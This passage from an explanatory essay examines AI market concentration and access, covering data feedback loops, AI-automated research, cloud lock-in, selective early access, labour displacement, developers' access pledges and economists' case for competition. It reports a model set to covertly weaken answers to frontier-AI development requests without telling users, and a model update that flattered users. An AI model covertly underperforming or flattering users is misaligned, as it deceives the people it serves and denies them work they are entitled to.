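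High fixed costs may limit the market to a few firms. For the same firms to stay in front, there must also be a feedback loop in which being ahead helps a firm get further ahead.

User data could make a developer's lead permanent, but only if the data improve its next model enough. Suppose a developer's model is 10% better than its rival's, so it attracts more users, whose corrections help train the next version. If the extra data make the next model 11% better than the rival's, the lead will keep growing. If they make it only 8% better, the lead will shrink to about 6% in the generation after that and eventually disappear.

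The main advocates of this argument disagree about how strong it is. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Narechania and Sitaraman think the first product on the market may gain an "insurmountable lead" because it learns from real customers before any competitor can. Korinek and Vipra think user data are not the main source of improvement in general-purpose models. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a data loop can favour trailing firms if each extra batch of data adds less than the one before.

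In Zhang and Zhang's model, a firm's stock of useful data D changes at the rate ηQ − μD, where Q is how much people use its AI model, η is how much useful data each use yields, and μ is how quickly old data go out of date. They conclude that a firm's lead fades if η/μ is below a certain threshold and grows into monopoly if it is above. The idea of a threshold is sound, but their formula for it is doubtful, because η and μ cancel out of the condition once D settles at ηQ/μ. A more robust result is that even a leader must keep investing. If the best available technology improves by 10% a year, a firm that doesn't improve its AI model loses nearly 30% of that model's economic value each year.

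AI that helps build AI could be a stronger feedback loop. A laboratory with a better internal model can do research faster and build a better successor. Korinek and Vipra warn that this could let one laboratory increase its lead over the rest, unless further progress becomes difficult too quickly.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, state this condition precisely using an elasticity. It is the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when the efficiency of a laboratory's algorithms rises by 1%, with staff and chips held constant. Progress accelerates by itself if the elasticity is above one, but if it is below one, growth slows unless the laboratory adds more people or chips.

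The same condition determines whether a lead grows or shrinks. Suppose two laboratories have equal staff and chips and learn nothing from each other, and their algorithms score 121 and 100. With an elasticity of 0.5, the speed of improvement is proportional to the square root of the score, so the leader gains 11 points in the time the follower gains 10. The scores become 132 and 110, and the lead shrinks from 21% to 20%. With an elasticity of 1.5, the leader gains 13.3 points while the follower gains 10, and the lead grows to 22%.

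When AI progress speeds up, a laboratory that stays the same number of months behind the leader falls further behind in capability. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI did all AI research and nothing else held it back. A laboratory three months behind would then trail by as much progress as now takes two and a half years.

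AI does not yet seem to improve AI research enough for progress to accelerate by itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on an index of model capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for that to happen. They roughly estimate that the actual figure since coding agents appeared is 9%, though it has been rising. This estimate relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which are hard to interpret. Forecasters cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gave only an 18% chance that six years' progress would happen in two years in the near future, even if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects.

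Chan and colleagues list several things that could slow the loop, including diminishing returns, tasks that are hard to automate, training runs that can take three months or more, and a shortage of computing power for experiments. A computing shortage would slow everyone down but would not necessarily help followers, because the firms with the most chips could still run the most experiments.

A leading company's advantage spreads to its rivals because staff change employers, some researchers still publish, and companies study one another's products. The argument is weakest where it assumes that the advantage stays inside the company. Korinek and Vipra's September 2023 first draft described a market that GPT-4 dominated. A year later, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4. Writing for the LPE Project, Sitaraman recounts how DeepSeek, a small Chinese firm, matched or beat American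 companies with a fraction of their resources.

Competition for talent can strengthen or weaken the leading firms' control. Korinek and Vipra point out that new entrants have to pay a premium to hire researchers away from the leaders. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reports that the top firms are taking a growing share of the AI workers who change jobs. But everyone who leaves a top firm takes some of its know-how with them.

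The fact that rivals caught up in the past is weaker evidence about the future than it seems, because AI was doing little of the research then. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. Current competition is a better test. If firms whose AI does most of their research still regularly lose the lead, the feedback loop from AI to AI research is not strong enough to sustain a monopoly. If the best models pull further ahead with each generation and their owners' profit margins widen, the loop probably is strong enough.

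### Holding on without a better model

A firm could also keep its position by controlling what its rivals need. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that power in one layer of the AI industry, such as cloud computing, can spread to the others. A company with a new word processor may struggle to compete with Microsoft Office without an AI assistant, and to build one it may need to rent computers from Microsoft or another large cloud company. Customers find it hard to leave a cloud provider because different providers' systems don't work well together, contracts last for years and providers charge fees for moving data out. Some smaller search engines license Microsoft's search system, and Microsoft has threatened to cut off those that use it to train AI models.

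This is a more secure basis for power than a technical lead, since a start-up with a clever new algorithm still has to rent computers. It also means that competition among models isn't enough to disprove the argument. Disproving it would require evidence that customers move easily between cloud providers and that independent applications thrive alongside those of the large companies.

Integration can also benefit customers, as Korinek and Vipra acknowledge. If a chipmaker, a cloud company and a model developer each add a profit margin, the final price includes all three margins. A company that does all three jobs may charge less.

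### Who gets the best models first

A developer may also affect inequality among its customers by choosing who gets its best model first. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, includes this among the risks to competition in its June 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*. It gives the example of Anthropic, which released its Mythos models only to selected companies, for cybersecurity reasons. The OECD thinks such arrangements can give established firms in cloud computing, cybersecurity or finance an undue advantage. Korinek and Vipra mention an earlier case, in which OpenAI gave the language-learning company Duolingo, the payments company Stripe and the bank Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4.

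When some firms get access to a model first, their competitors lose, and then so do the competitors' owners and workers. Suppose two security companies sell the same service, and one gets a model that finds software flaws six months before the other. The first company can sign customers to contracts lasting several years, and the second may still be without those customers long after it gets the same model.

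AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could add to this advantage. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) describes inequality in whether people or firms have agents, how good those agents are and how many they can run. A large company might use its private data to build better agents, attract more customers with them and so collect more data. But cheap agents could also let a small firm do work that used to require a large staff, and the paper leaves open which effect will be stronger. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets* finds that AI's effect on competition depends heavily on the industry, the size of the firm and its access to data and other inputs.

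Selective access can harm the firms left out even without a monopoly, but only if they have no other supplier. If developers had similar models, a company that Anthropic turned away could buy from OpenAI or Google instead, and each developer would lose sales by refusing customers. The harm would return if all the developers restricted access at once, whether because their models were dangerous, because chips were scarce or because a government told them to. Such restrictions would affect competition even if there were good reasons for them. Korinek and Vipra accept that safety would have to take priority over a competitive market if AI became dangerous enough.

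Researchers should be able to measure this effect by comparing firms that had early access with similar firms that did not, a year or two after the model became available to everyone. If the early firms no longer had higher sales or profits than the others, the head start did not matter much. The comparison would need care because developers tend to choose partners that are already successful.

### Countries that buy AI but do not make it

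The same division may arise between countries. According to the OECD, the overwhelming majority of leading models come from the United States or China. Other countries can still become more productive by using these models, but will capture only a small share of the rents from developing AI. Narechania and Sitaraman add that the companies profit from data they collect worldwide, while their owners and best-paid staff live in a few rich countries.

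How much this matters depends on how large the rents are. Suppose hospitals in a country without developers pay $100 million a year for an AI service that saves them $300 million and costs the developer $40 million to provide. The country is $200 million better off, and $60 million goes abroad as rent. If competition pushed the price down to $40 million, the hospitals would keep that $60 million too. So if developers competed fiercely, a country without any would miss out on little rent, and it might do better than the countries whose investors paid for the training.

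Dependence on foreign suppliers is a separate problem, and competition does less to solve it. The OECD warns that importing countries could face price rises, interruptions, selective access, export controls and conflicts over regulation. Even if four American companies compete fiercely, a single American export control can cut off access to all four. Users in the importing country cannot vote for the government that imposes it. Having suppliers under different governments protects these users, as does having open-weight models and enough chips at home to run them.

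Language also puts many people at a disadvantage. The OECD reports that most models still do not support many languages, and that they perform much worse in other supported languages than in English. This may have little to do with monopoly, since competing firms also focus on the languages with the most paying customers.

The worry about dependence would be largely unfounded if importing countries could replace a supplier within weeks and at little cost. Stronger evidence against it would be a country losing access to a major supplier while its hospitals, banks and ministries carried on much as before.

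### If AI replaces workers

The argument about work is that income will move from people who earn wages to people who own models and chips. If AI could do most jobs, this shift would affect far more people than the other effects of concentration. Korinek and Vipra consider the extreme case, in which AI can do any cognitive task and the market for AI models becomes, in effect, the entire economy. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add only 0.07% a year to growth over the following decade. If that were right, they say, market concentration in AI would have little importance in economic history.

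A monopoly AI developer could keep most of the savings from automation. Suppose an insurer pays a worker $100 to process a batch of claims, and a model can do it for $20 in chip time and electricity. A monopolist could charge $95 and keep $75. If several developers competed, the price would fall towards $20 and the insurer would save up to $80. Insurers that compete with each other would pass most of this on to their customers. The worker loses $100 of work in both cases, and benefits from competition only as a consumer, through cheaper insurance.

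Even if developers compete, some of the $20 may be rent. If chips are scarce, the companies that make or own them can charge more than the chips cost to produce. Strong competition between models may therefore enrich chip companies instead of customers.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) examines how long the effect on wages might last. In the paper's basic model, AI takes over the tasks it can do outside the AI industry, and the pay of the workers it replaces falls relative to others'. The gap stops growing once AI has taken over all of those tasks. If AI also helps to produce AI, the AI industry keeps replacing its own workers, output keeps growing, and the wage gap keeps widening. Whether the gap stops growing depends on what AI can do, not on how many firms sell it.

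Some of the harm could reach people whose jobs are safe. One of the 272 experts consulted for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) feared that very rich AI companies would buy up assets across the economy. Other people might experience this as a cost-of-living crisis because they would have to compete with AI companies for land and housing.

The argument assumes that AI mostly replaces workers instead of making them more productive, and that new kinds of work do not appear quickly enough to make up for the lost jobs. The argument would look wrong if AI did much of the economy's work while wages kept their share of national income and workers exposed to AI found jobs with similar pay. It also assumes that few people own the companies. If everyone owned an equal share, a shift of income from wages to profits would not by itself increase inequality.

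### Influence over the rules

The remaining argument is about who decides how AI is run. Narechania and Sitaraman describe three ways economic power can become political power. Companies lobby, often on taxes and labour law as well as their own industry. Rich individuals have more influence than other people at every stage of politics. And if people get much of their information through a few models, whoever controls those models can influence what the public talks about.

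The evidence cited for the influence of the rich comes from political science about the United States. Several studies there have found that when wealthy people and the majority want different things, the majority's preferences have almost no effect on policy. These findings concern wealth in general, so they apply to AI only if AI makes a small group much richer.

Even firms that compete fiercely may all want lower taxes and weaker liability for the harm their models do, and they can pay a trade association to argue for both. Competition limits their influence mainly on questions that divide them, such as whether to restrict open-weight models. It also leaves them less profit to spend on lobbying, although investors may supply money long before a company makes a profit. Competition does more to limit a firm's control over information, because someone who distrusts one chatbot can try another.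 It also weakens threats to withdraw an essential service, which work only if customers have no good substitute.

AI could also remove a less obvious check on power, which is the need for other people's cooperation. Employees who object to a project can currently refuse to work on it, resign or warn the public. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that companies will need fewer human researchers, which could leave fewer people in control of AI development. Chan and colleagues raise the same concern about governments that automate important state functions. They also argue that existing checks work only while no one can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others".

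This is a reason to worry about any small group that controls the best AI, including a government. Nationalising the developers would reduce the influence of private shareholders, but it would also give the most capable models to a government that already has police and an army. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer to divide power through an antimonopoly approach, which combines public options and support for new producers with the utility rules described earlier, such as making companies serve similar customers on equal terms.

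Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to act before any harm is proven, because of the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, regulators know too little about it to write good rules, and by the time they know enough, the companies may be too powerful to regulate. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that the AI industry's structure is stable enough to regulate now, even though the technology is changing quickly. This is more plausible for chips and cloud computing, where entry is slow, than for models. They expected only one or a few models to emerge for each type of use, but many companies have since caught up. One test of whether the largest AI companies are too powerful to regulate would be whether legislatures pass and enforce strict rules that those companies jointly oppose.

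## Developers' case: private companies can put AI in everyone's hands

The biggest AI developers say everyone should have AI, and OpenAI adds that a handful of companies should not hold all the power over it. The developers think private business will get AI to people fastest. They nearly always use "access" to mean using a model, and say much less about letting people modify it, share in its profits or decide how it should behave.

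### A right to AI, within limits

OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, called for a "Right to AI" in *To get AI right, it should be a right* (August 2025). He compared AI to electricity and clean water and wrote that nobody should be locked out of modern life for lack of money. Under this right, free AI tools would be widely available, safe and always improving. People could switch easily between products and take their data with them. Governments would teach AI skills in schools, use AI in public services, open up their data and speed up planning decisions on power plants and data centres.

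Lehane's right covers a useful tool, but not "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems". It is also unclear who would have to provide this tool. Lehane asks lawmakers to mandate a choice of AI products, but not to make any company offer a free one. In the March 2026 remark quoted earlier, Sam Altman added that people would buy intelligence "from us on a meter" (Dellinger, 2026, *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*). The law can still make a private, metered service a right. English water companies, for example, may not disconnect households that fall behind on their bills, but Lehane proposes no such rule for AI.

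OpenAI returned to the idea in April 2026 with *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a paper of "early and exploratory" suggestions. The newsletter Rift Dispatch quotes its call to treat access to AI as "foundational for participation in the modern economy". The paper compares this to mass literacy campaigns. It pays particular attention to workers, small businesses, schools, libraries and underserved communities, and proposes a public wealth fund. *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You*, from the newsletter Hybrid Horizons, describes the bargain as "universal access to ordinary AI" with narrow controls on the most powerful systems.

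Later that month, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that either a few companies will control superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the smartest humans, or people will hold that power in a decentralised way. He prefers decentralisation, so he wants to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), promised everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They also argued that wide access is safer because more people can then help defend against AI's dangers. For instance, if models become good at finding software flaws, the people who maintain important software can use them to find and fix those flaws first.

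Altman and Pachocki begin with electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, but private power companies left most American farms unconnected until the mid-1930s, when the federal government began lending money to rural cooperatives to build their own lines. Literacy also spread largely through taxpayer-funded schools. Both comparisons suggest that the poorest and most remote customers may need public money. OpenAI seems to accept this. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, reports that the April paper raises the possibility of governments subsidising access.

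Malta is an early example of a state arranging access to a private model. *Access to Artificial Intelligence as an Economic Advantage*, an essay from the law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec, describes the country's May 2026 agreement with OpenAI, which gives every citizen who completes a short AI course a free year of a paid ChatGPT plan. This is far quicker than building a national model, but it is unclear what access people will have when the year ends.

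### How paying customers support free users

Most of OpenAI's users pay nothing. Early in 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, or about 17 free users for each subscriber. Suppose a free user costs $1 a month to serve, and a subscription leaves $10 a month after the subscriber's own costs. The 17 free users would cost $17 a month, leaving the company $7 short per subscriber before training costs. Business customers, advertisers and investors would have to make up the difference. If the cost of serving a free user halved, the 17 would cost $8.50 and the subscription would cover them.

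OpenAI was drawing on all of these sources. Businesses supplied more than 40% of its revenue, and within six weeks an advertising trial was bringing in over $100 million on an annual basis, though that is only about 12 cents a year per free user. Investors put in far more because they expect profits later. According to Palazzolo's *Why OpenAI's DevDay Looked Like Catch-Up*, OpenAI was planning in the autumn of 2026 to raise another $30 billion at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion.

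Charging different customers different prices partly resolves the pricing dilemma described earlier. A firm that charges businesses more and offers everyone else a free or cheap version can recover its training costs and turn fewer people away.

In *Our principles*, Altman argues that AI can reach everyone only if the infrastructure becomes much cheaper, which requires building a great deal of it and developing new technology. This is his explanation for OpenAI decisions that he admits "look weird", such as buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small. For the same reason, OpenAI wants to own more of its supply chain and build data centres around the world.

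OpenAI, a private company, reaches far more people than any publicly run AI service. Its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published at its September developer conference, reports 1.2 billion weekly users. New abilities are also quickly becoming available at lower prices. 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the conference, says that OpenAI introduced a model nearly as capable as its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at a fifth of the price. At the same event, OpenAI launched Dots, AI agents that work in the background, for customers on its more expensive plans. Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that by early December OpenAI had opened them to a cheaper paid plan, citing improved efficiency.

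But the number of weekly users does not show how much AI each person gets, since someone who asks one question a week counts the same as someone who runs agents all day. Another Chinese report, 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026), puts the weekly users of ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's tools for office work and programming, at 35 million, or about 3% of the total. OpenAI also used the conference to launch a $500 plan with 25 times the usage allowance of its basic Plus subscription. Free users can get a better service every year and still fall further behind the people who pay most. That would still satisfy Lehane's right, which requires the free tools to improve but not to match the paid ones.

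OpenAI's public policy agenda (2026) reports that more of the company's users earn under $100,000 than over it, which OpenAI says mirrors the global workforce. This comparison provides little information about poverty among users, since the great majority of the world's workers earn far less than $100,000.

### Where the companies differ

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about advertising. In February 2026 Anthropic said it would keep ads out of Claude and ran commercials making fun of chatbots that slip sales pitches into personal conversations. OpenAI has ruled out such pitches, according to The Decoder, which questions how far people can trust that promise. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied to the commercials that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", while OpenAI had to reach billions who could not pay for a subscription, as quoted in CX Today's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Criticizes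 Anthropic over Claude Advertising Campaign*. Claude also has a free version, so the dispute is about how many free users a company can support without ads.

Google and Meta already use advertising to fund free services for billions of people, and can add AI to those services. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone, much as OpenAI now promises a personal AGI. Both companies have also done more than Anthropic to let people modify models. Google publishes the weights of its small Gemma models but keeps Gemini closed, and Meta published the weights of its Llama models before it turned towards closed models.

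Anthropic gives different people different versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two. Anyone can use Fable, but it passes certain requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to an older model. Mythos runs without the relevant safeguards, and Anthropic restricts it to selected partners. In early Anthropic data quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no such handover. Most people therefore get nearly the full model, but how much of it they get depends on whether Anthropic trusts them as well as on what they can pay.

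The promise of AI for everyone may not extend to every country either. Altman has described AI as a contest in which democracies must spread the technology's benefits before authoritarian governments use it to expand their power. Stan (2026) reports in *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* that Anthropic takes a harder line and wants tighter controls on chip exports. Such controls limit who can train models and run them at scale, even when the weights are free.

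Supporters of open research want wider access for people who build and study AI models, whereas a free chatbot mainly helps people who use them. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, warns of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can work on the most advanced AI only if a few companies let them. To widen access, Konwinski proposes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* a research commons with its own large supply of computing power, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies. Konwinski compares this to the early internet, whose open protocols let people build new products without permission. The commons would have less money than the largest laboratories, but Konwinski hopes its researchers would find ideas that those laboratories overlook.

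### Use without ownership or a say

Altman presents a choice between power for a few companies and power for the people. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that this leaves out a market with many competing providers. If decentralisation only means that everybody has an account, OpenAI can run every account from its own data centres and still say it has spread power widely. Its customers would own no part of the model and have no vote on its rules.

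OpenAI's leaders have answers to this. Lehane wants a "vast ecosystem" of competing AI companies and rules that make switching easy. Altman writes that democratic processes, not just AI laboratories, should settle the key decisions about AI. Altman and Pachocki support an international body that could coordinate a slowdown in frontier development when necessary. The April paper also recommends structured ways for the public to influence how models behave, but Salvaggio objects that OpenAI could introduce these itself without waiting for governments. So far, OpenAI has taken more modest steps. It invited comments on the paper and received more than 400, though it alone decides what to do with the ideas people suggest. It also offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models.

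Salvaggio also criticises OpenAI's record in California. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, a frontier-model safety bill that included CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups, researchers and community groups. OpenAI opposed the bill and lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, and he did. Salvaggio argues that OpenAI adopted the ideals of public infrastructure after helping to defeat a real example of it.

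OpenAI's opposition to the bill is weak evidence that it objects to public computing, because most of the bill covered other matters, including safety audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Salvaggio accepts that OpenAI may have objected to the details, or to a state making such rules at all. By June 2026, OpenAI supported SB 53, a later California law that revived the plan for CalCompute. The veto of the earlier bill still delayed the cluster.

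### When the provider changes the terms

People who rely on a company's model also rely on the company to keep providing the same service. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the 319-page system card mentioned a hidden limit. Willison quotes the original wording in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. If a request seemed to be about developing frontier models, such as building the infrastructure for large training runs or designing AI chips, Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

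Researchers protested within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the covert loss of access "appalling". Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do so. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy lent support to people who say that companies exaggerate AI's dangers to justify monopoly.

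The next day Anthropic announced that it would make the limit visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a fuller statement in which the company explained why it had hidden the limit. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so a robust one takes longer to build, while a hidden safeguard can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. It called its decision "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice each time. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal with a reason. Anthropic warned that the visible version might block more legitimate requests at first.

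Anthropic kept the restriction itself. In the revised system card, Anthropic says it worries about speeding up other developers whose models might be as dangerous as its own but less well protected, though it is uncertain how serious this risk is. Its terms of service already forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The restriction therefore serves Anthropic's commercial interests as well as its stated safety goal, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each mattered.

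The protests changed the policy faster than a regulator probably could have. But the people who protested were experts with large audiences, and they knew about the limit only because Anthropic had disclosed it. An ordinary customer who gets a slightly worse answer about a medical bill is unlikely to notice, let alone start a public campaign. Konwinski's more basic complaint, which would apply even if Anthropic had made a better decision, is that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

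Altman says OpenAI's terms may change too. *Our principles* says the company may at times have to give users less freedom to make society more resilient. It promises to explain when and why the company's principles change, which would help users plan but wouldn't restore any freedom they lose.

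## Economists' case for leaving provision to competing firms

The economists' case for the market relies on competition, which could keep AI cheap even if no company cared about wide access. "Access" here mostly means using a model at a low price. The developers' case, by contrast, depends on the public trusting particular companies.

Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor who draw on economics, make the most detailed case for leaving provision to competing firms. They agree that training a leading model is expensive and producing each answer is cheap, but deny that this makes AI a natural monopoly.

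### Catching up is cheaper than leading

The cost of training a model to a given standard falls quickly as researchers find better methods. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that it halves every eight months. In the earlier example, a second firm had to spend another $1 billion to match the first. If it waits two years, that cost halves three times, to $125 million. If it then sells half a billion units that cost $1 each to serve, it can break even at $1.25 a unit, whereas the first firm had to charge $2 on a billion units. Goldstein and Salib compare this to a 19th-century railway. If the cost of laying track had halved every eight months, a competitor could soon have built a second line and charged less.

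Goldstein and Salib call this strategy fast-following, and their main example is DeepSeek's V3 model. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, released in March 2023. DeepSeek released V3, a better model, 21 months later and reported a training cost of just over $5 million. At the estimated rate of decline in training costs, the cost should have fallen only to about $16 million. Critics point out that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research behind its method. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI had research costs too, and that anyone can now copy what DeepSeek did.

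Followers also benefit from diminishing returns. A model's performance rises as a power law of the computing power used to train it, so each improvement takes far more computing than the last. Suppose performance is proportional to C^0.1, where C is computing power. Doubling performance then takes about a thousand times as much computing, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing gets a model that performs 79% as well.

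How much the remaining gap matters depends on the task. The weaker model may draft letters just as well but miss the software flaw that a security company needs to find. Goldstein and Salib accept that a leading firm can charge monopoly prices for tasks that no open-weight model can do. Those tasks may be few, but they could be the most valuable.

Goldstein and Salib also consider training costs small compared with the market. They suggest that GPT-5 may have cost $1 billion to train and that serving OpenAI's users costs perhaps $5 billion, against expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. But a company that wants to stay at the frontier must also pay for researchers, failed experiments and the next model. Frontier developers lose money overall, which Goldstein and Salib attribute mainly to investment in research and growth. If companies must keep making that investment to stay at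 the frontier, it is also a fixed cost, and the frontier has room for fewer firms than the training figures imply. Their case for competition is stronger for firms behind the frontier, which can avoid much of this spending.

Customers' tastes also allow several firms to compete. Someone who prefers Claude for programming and ChatGPT for mathematics may pay for both, even if one is better on average.

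### Training without users' data

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that user data will keep a leader ahead through the feedback loop described earlier. They think reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) has made such data much less important.

Developers start with a model that has already learned from large amounts of text. They build an environment, which is a set of problems whose answers can be checked automatically, such as mathematics questions or programs that must pass certain tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, writing out long chains of reasoning. Training then adjusts the weights to make the reasoning behind correct answers more likely, and the process repeats. This requires no customers, so a new company that can't buy years of conversations with a rival's users can still do it by hiring engineers and renting chips.

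Too much user data can make a model worse. In 2025 OpenAI found that an update to its GPT-4o model flattered people. Goldstein and Salib take this as a sign that the model was trained too much on users' preferences.

This argument works best for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, and is weaker for work that only the customer can judge. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a model that learns an electrician's job by watching video and directing a person's hands. They think user data could become important again in such cases, though the developer might pay people to teach the model instead.

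### Why developers publish their weights, and why they may stop

Fast-following helps the public most when followers publish their weights, as DeepSeek and Alibaba have done. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of how a developer decides how open to be. In this model, access means being able to adapt an AI model as well as paying to use it.

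The customer in this model is a company that builds an application, such as a coding assistant, on a developer's AI model. The developer sets a fee for each use and chooses how much to disclose, from basic documentation to downloadable weights. Disclosing more makes the AI model cheaper to adapt, so the customer builds a better application, people use it more and the developer collects more fees. However, some of what the developer discloses also makes it easier to adapt a rival's AI model, which becomes available in a second period.

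Experience works in the developer's favour. As the customer learns the AI model's strengths and quirks, adapting it again becomes cheaper. Let Q be how much the customer adapts and uses it in the first period, k how much that experience saves later, and η the developer's openness in the first period. If the rival charges the same fee in the second period, the customer stays when

kQ ≥ η.

In other words, it stays if its experience saves it at least as much as the published material would save it on the rival's model. The developer's best strategy depends on k:

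| Strategy | When it pays | Fee at first | Openness at first | Effect of a rule requiring full openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Experience saves little | High | Full | None |
| Defend | Experience saves more | High | Restricted | More openness at the same fee |
| Dominate | Experience saves most | Low | Partial, but greater than under Defend | More openness, but a high fee |

Under Dominate, the developer keeps its fee low because it expects the customer to stay. A rule requiring full openness makes the rival so attractive that the customer will leave anyway, so the developer raises its fee and earns what it can in the first period.

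In an illustrative example from Xu and colleagues, the fee can be either 0.5 or 2.5, and openness can be at most 1.5. If k is 0.26, the developer charges 0.5 and chooses openness of 1.41 without the rule. The rule raises openness to 1.5, but it also raises the fee to 2.5. Use in the first period falls from 5.4 to 3.1, while use in the second rises only from 13.6 to 14.1. The total benefit to companies and consumers falls by about 3%, which Xu and colleagues call an "openness trap".

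In this example, the trap appears only if k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the range that Xu and colleagues analyse. If k is 0.25, the same rule raises the total benefit by 6%. The trap can also disappear if experience with one AI model helps the customer adapt others. The result is therefore a reason for regulators to watch fees as well as how open the weights are, but not a general argument against openness. Subsidies can have a similar effect, because a developer may respond by raising its fee by more than the subsidy and disclosing less.

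Developers change how open they are. Meta released Muse Spark without downloadable weights in April 2026 as part of its turn towards closed models. OpenAI published weights for its gpt-oss models in August 2025 while keeping its flagship models closed.

Fast-following could survive closed weights, since rivals can still study a product that is on sale. It would be harder if leaders stopped releasing their best models at all, because rivals could not test those models or train on their outputs. A leader that withheld its best model would lose sales but could use the model to speed up its own research. Followers might then fall further behind, even if they could match today's models cheaply. Goldstein and Salib expect fast-following to continue "indefinitely", but their evidence comes mostly from a period when leaders sold their best models and AI did little of the research.

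### How much profit innovation needs

If rivals can copy a model cheaply within months, companies may not want to pay to develop the first one. Goldstein and Salib therefore defend some market power, using the theory of innovation that Aghion and Howitt published in 1992. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes the theory as a ladder in *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025). The firm with the best product is at the top and earns a monopoly profit until another firm makes something better. The longer firms expect to stay at the top, the more they invest in research, but more research also means that each leader loses its place sooner.

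In this theory, the value of an innovation to the firm that makes it is

V = π / (r + λ),

where π is the yearly profit, r is the interest rate and λ is the average number of times a year that a better product would replace it. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $1 billion a year above the cost of serving customers, and the interest rate is 5%. If the firm expects to lead for two years, λ is 0.5 and the model is worth $1.8 billion. If it expects to lead for only six months, λ is 2 and the model is worth about $490 million, so training it would lose money.

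Price regulation reduces profit. If a regulator halved the profit of the firm that expects to lead for two years, the value of its model would fall to about $910 million, so the firm would not train it. Users would pay less for existing models but wait longer for better ones. Goldstein and Salib suspect that the current market is close to the right balance, with about four frontier firms earning high profits for a short time before others catch up. They advise doing nothing about market power in AI, at least for now.

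Goldstein and Salib also fear that under utility regulation the government would choose which improvements to pursue, either by setting standards or by inviting bids to build a specified product. Experts disagree deeply about how AI will advance, so they would rather let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail. This is a good objection to price caps and to licensing a single provider. It is weaker against rules that require companies to treat similar customers equally or to let customers switch easily, since companies would still be free to choose their prices and designs.

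Goldstein and Salib are sceptical of a public option too. To compete at the frontier, a government would have to bid for scarce chips and for researchers whom Meta has reportedly offered $100 million. Its spending might also mostly replace private investment. They would support a public laboratory with a specific goal that companies were unlikely to pursue.

The theory doesn't imply that higher profits are always better. *From stagnation to sustained growth* explains that firms can invest too little in research because later inventors build on their work without paying for it. They can also invest too much, because a slightly better product can take all of a rival's profit while adding little for customers.

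In the 1992 theory, competition simply discourages innovation, as Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) explain in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*. Goldstein and Salib also credit that theory with showing that innovation peaks at a moderate level of competition, but this "inverted U" came later. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, developed a theory that produces the pattern and found strong evidence for it in data on British firms.

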